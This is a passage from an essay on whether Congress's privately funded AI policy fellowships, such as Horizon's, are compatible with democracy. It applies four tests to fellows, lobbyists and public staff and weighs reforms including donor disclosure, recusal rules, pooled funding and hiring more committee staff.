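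Defenders can also argue that when many donors with different views pay for research and fellows, no single donor dominates, and minorities can support ideas that a majority would never fund. AI policy has some of this variety, since Humanity AI, the technology companies and the Koch network all pay for different arguments. But these donors are nearly all rich. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to Reich, asks whether the government really under-represents the views of the rich, so that their foundations are needed to balance it.

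Perhaps the best defence of the fellowships is that if Horizon closed, congressional offices would still need someone to explain how AI works and would probably rely even more on company briefings. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Zwetsloot said that government needs its own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it. This is a good reason not to abolish the fellowships before something replaces them, but it doesn't make them democratic. The Campaign Legal Center objects to AI companies' election spending because it lets a tiny, wealthy group drown out everyone else, and a foundation backed mainly by one couple is also such a group.

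### Four tests

Four questions help to separate these concerns:

- **Equality:** could people of ordinary means provide the same help?
- **Transparency:** can an outsider easily find out who is paying?
- **Accountability:** does the adviser answer to somebody whom voters can remove?
- **Contestability:** can opponents learn of the advice in time to answer it?

The table applies them to people who might advise a senator on an AI bill.

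| | Fellow funded by Open Philanthropy | Fellow funded by a company | Registered lobbyist | Permanent public employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Fails: very few people can pay for an aide | Fails for the same reason | Fails: good lobbyists are expensive | Passes: taxpayers pay |
| Transparency | Partly passes: the Senate form may name only Horizon | Partly passes: the form may name only the programme | Mostly passes: public reports name the client | Passes: salaries are public |
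| Accountability | Partly passes: the senator is in charge, but voters can't remove the donor | Partly passes for the same reason | Fails: works for the client | Passes: works for the senator |
| Contestability | Weak: the advice is private | Weak: the advice is private | Better: rivals can see who is lobbying and respond | Weak: the advice is private |

The two fellows score the same on all four tests. A company may profit from the bill and Open Philanthropy may not, which matters for a conflict-of-interest rule, but profit is not a criterion in any of the tests. Someone who objects on democratic grounds should therefore object to both arrangements about equally.

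The lobbyist does better than either fellow on transparency and contestability, because the senator and everyone else know that a lobbyist is there to argue for a client. A fellow's advantage is that she takes instructions from the senator, but that also makes her advice look like the office's own.

Opponents don't hear the advice a fellow gives a senator in private, but they don't hear a public employee's advice either. Senators need some private advice, so privacy isn't an objection to fellows in particular. Opponents can properly discount a fellow's advice only if they know who paid for it.

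### If the funder held the opposite view

People tend to be more relaxed about donors they agree with. A billionaire who believes strict AI rules will delay cures for cancer might pay a nonprofit to recruit people interested in innovation, train them and help them find jobs in the Senate. If the nonprofit took no policy positions, the senators supervised the fellows and everybody obeyed the law, Horizon's defenders should accept these fellows for the reasons they give for accepting Horizon's. If they would feel uneasy, part of their defence depends on liking the cause. A critic of Horizon who would welcome the new fellows as a healthy counterweight is also judging partly by the cause.

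David Skaggs's hypothetical about fellows funded by the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC) works in a similar way. But AIPAC presses Congress for particular decisions, whereas Horizon takes no positions and some of Open Philanthropy's grantees don't share its fears, so one could consistently ban AIPAC's fellows and allow Horizon's. Skaggs was asking for full disclosure, though, and it's hard to see why voters should know about one donor and not the other.

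Some critics seem to apply the same standard to different groups. Suresh Venkatasubramanian compared Horizon's network with Eric Schmidt's, and Tim Stretton has criticised fellows funded by industry as well as those funded by philanthropy. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, attacked Horizon even though most of the congressional fellows it counted worked for Republicans, so partisan interest doesn't fully explain its criticism.

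The best evidence is POGO's 2016 request for House disclosure, which predates the argument about AI. The groups that joined the request included the National Taxpayers Union and the Rutherford Institute. Horizon was founded six years later, so these groups could not have known which organization's fellows the rule would embarrass.

Saunders-Hastings sets aside the aims of particular donors, so her argument should apply whatever the funder believes. This is a problem for critics who want philanthropy to spend more on bias and privacy, because Humanity AI's money also comes from foundations that voters can't remove.

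### What reforms would fix

Publishing donors' names online would meet the objection about transparency if the rule covered the original donor and not only the organisation that makes the payment. Stretton found a Senate form that listed the governing board of the University of California as the source of a fellow's pay. The senator later said the fellow had come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the university managed. Horizon has a similar problem, because donor-advised funds can hide the people behind its grants. A workable rule might require each programme to name every known donor who provides more than, say, a tenth of its income.

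Requiring reports on who pays for fellows would not be an unusual burden, since Congress already requires similar reports for staff trips. But disclosure would not change the fact that Moskovitz can afford to pay for a fellow and most people can't.

Recusal rules, which keep a fellow away from subjects that matter to her sponsor, address the objection about conflicts of interest. But the subsidy theory suggests that the sponsor still helps the senator work on AI, though less directly. If the fellow spends her year answering letters about pensions, the aide who used to answer them has time to write an AI bill.

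Stretton also wants the House to bar former fellows from lobbying their old office for a year. This cooling-off period would make it harder to use a fellowship to build contacts for a later lobbying campaign. It would not address influence during the fellowship, or fellows who stay on as staff, as one did at the Senate Commerce Committee.

One donor would find it harder to dominate if several foundations paid into a common fund and a separate board chose the fellows. Saunders-Hastings doubts that pooling makes giving democratic. She calls even groups of middle-class donors who decide together "highly deliberative aristocratic" bodies, because the people affected by their decisions have no vote. A pool of billionaires would be even less democratic. Her proposal to allow tax deductions only for unrestricted gifts would change little here, because Horizon and RAND's chief executive already had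 wide discretion over the donors' money.

The *Boston Review* reply suggests cutting the tax breaks for foundations and using the added tax revenue to fund a contest that anyone could enter, with a jury or a lottery choosing the winners. Congress could fund fellowships this way without letting either party's leaders or a billionaire pick the programme.

Hiring more committee staff would do the most to reduce inequality inside Congress, because taxpayers would pay for the advisers and members could choose any expert they liked. It would also be cheap. At Horizon's current rates for pay and benefits, Congress could employ 15 advisers, as many as the fellows the Washington Examiner counted in congressional offices, for about $2.2 million a year. Members who still wanted fellows could no longer say that they had no alternative.

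A new technology assessment office could give every member of Congress the same analysis, whichever donors or companies were interested in the subject. One complaint against the old office was that it was slow, but Germany kept its equivalent, which produced a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to Transformer. Governments can also allow higher salaries, as Britain did by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay. But an assessment office wouldn't draft a senator's bill, so Senate offices might keep accepting free fellows to do that.

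None of these reforms would stop rich donors from having much more influence than other people over think tanks and public debate. Lechterman's proposal, the most ambitious, would give every citizen an equal voucher to donate and let nonprofits fund their advocacy and other expressive work only with vouchers. People who wanted to give more could buy extra vouchers at a steeply rising price. The scheme would probably face a free speech challenge in US courts. It would also make unpopular ideas harder to fund. Ten years ago, very few citizens would have spent their voucher on research into AI catastrophe, so a more equal system might have left the government with fewer people who had thought about it.
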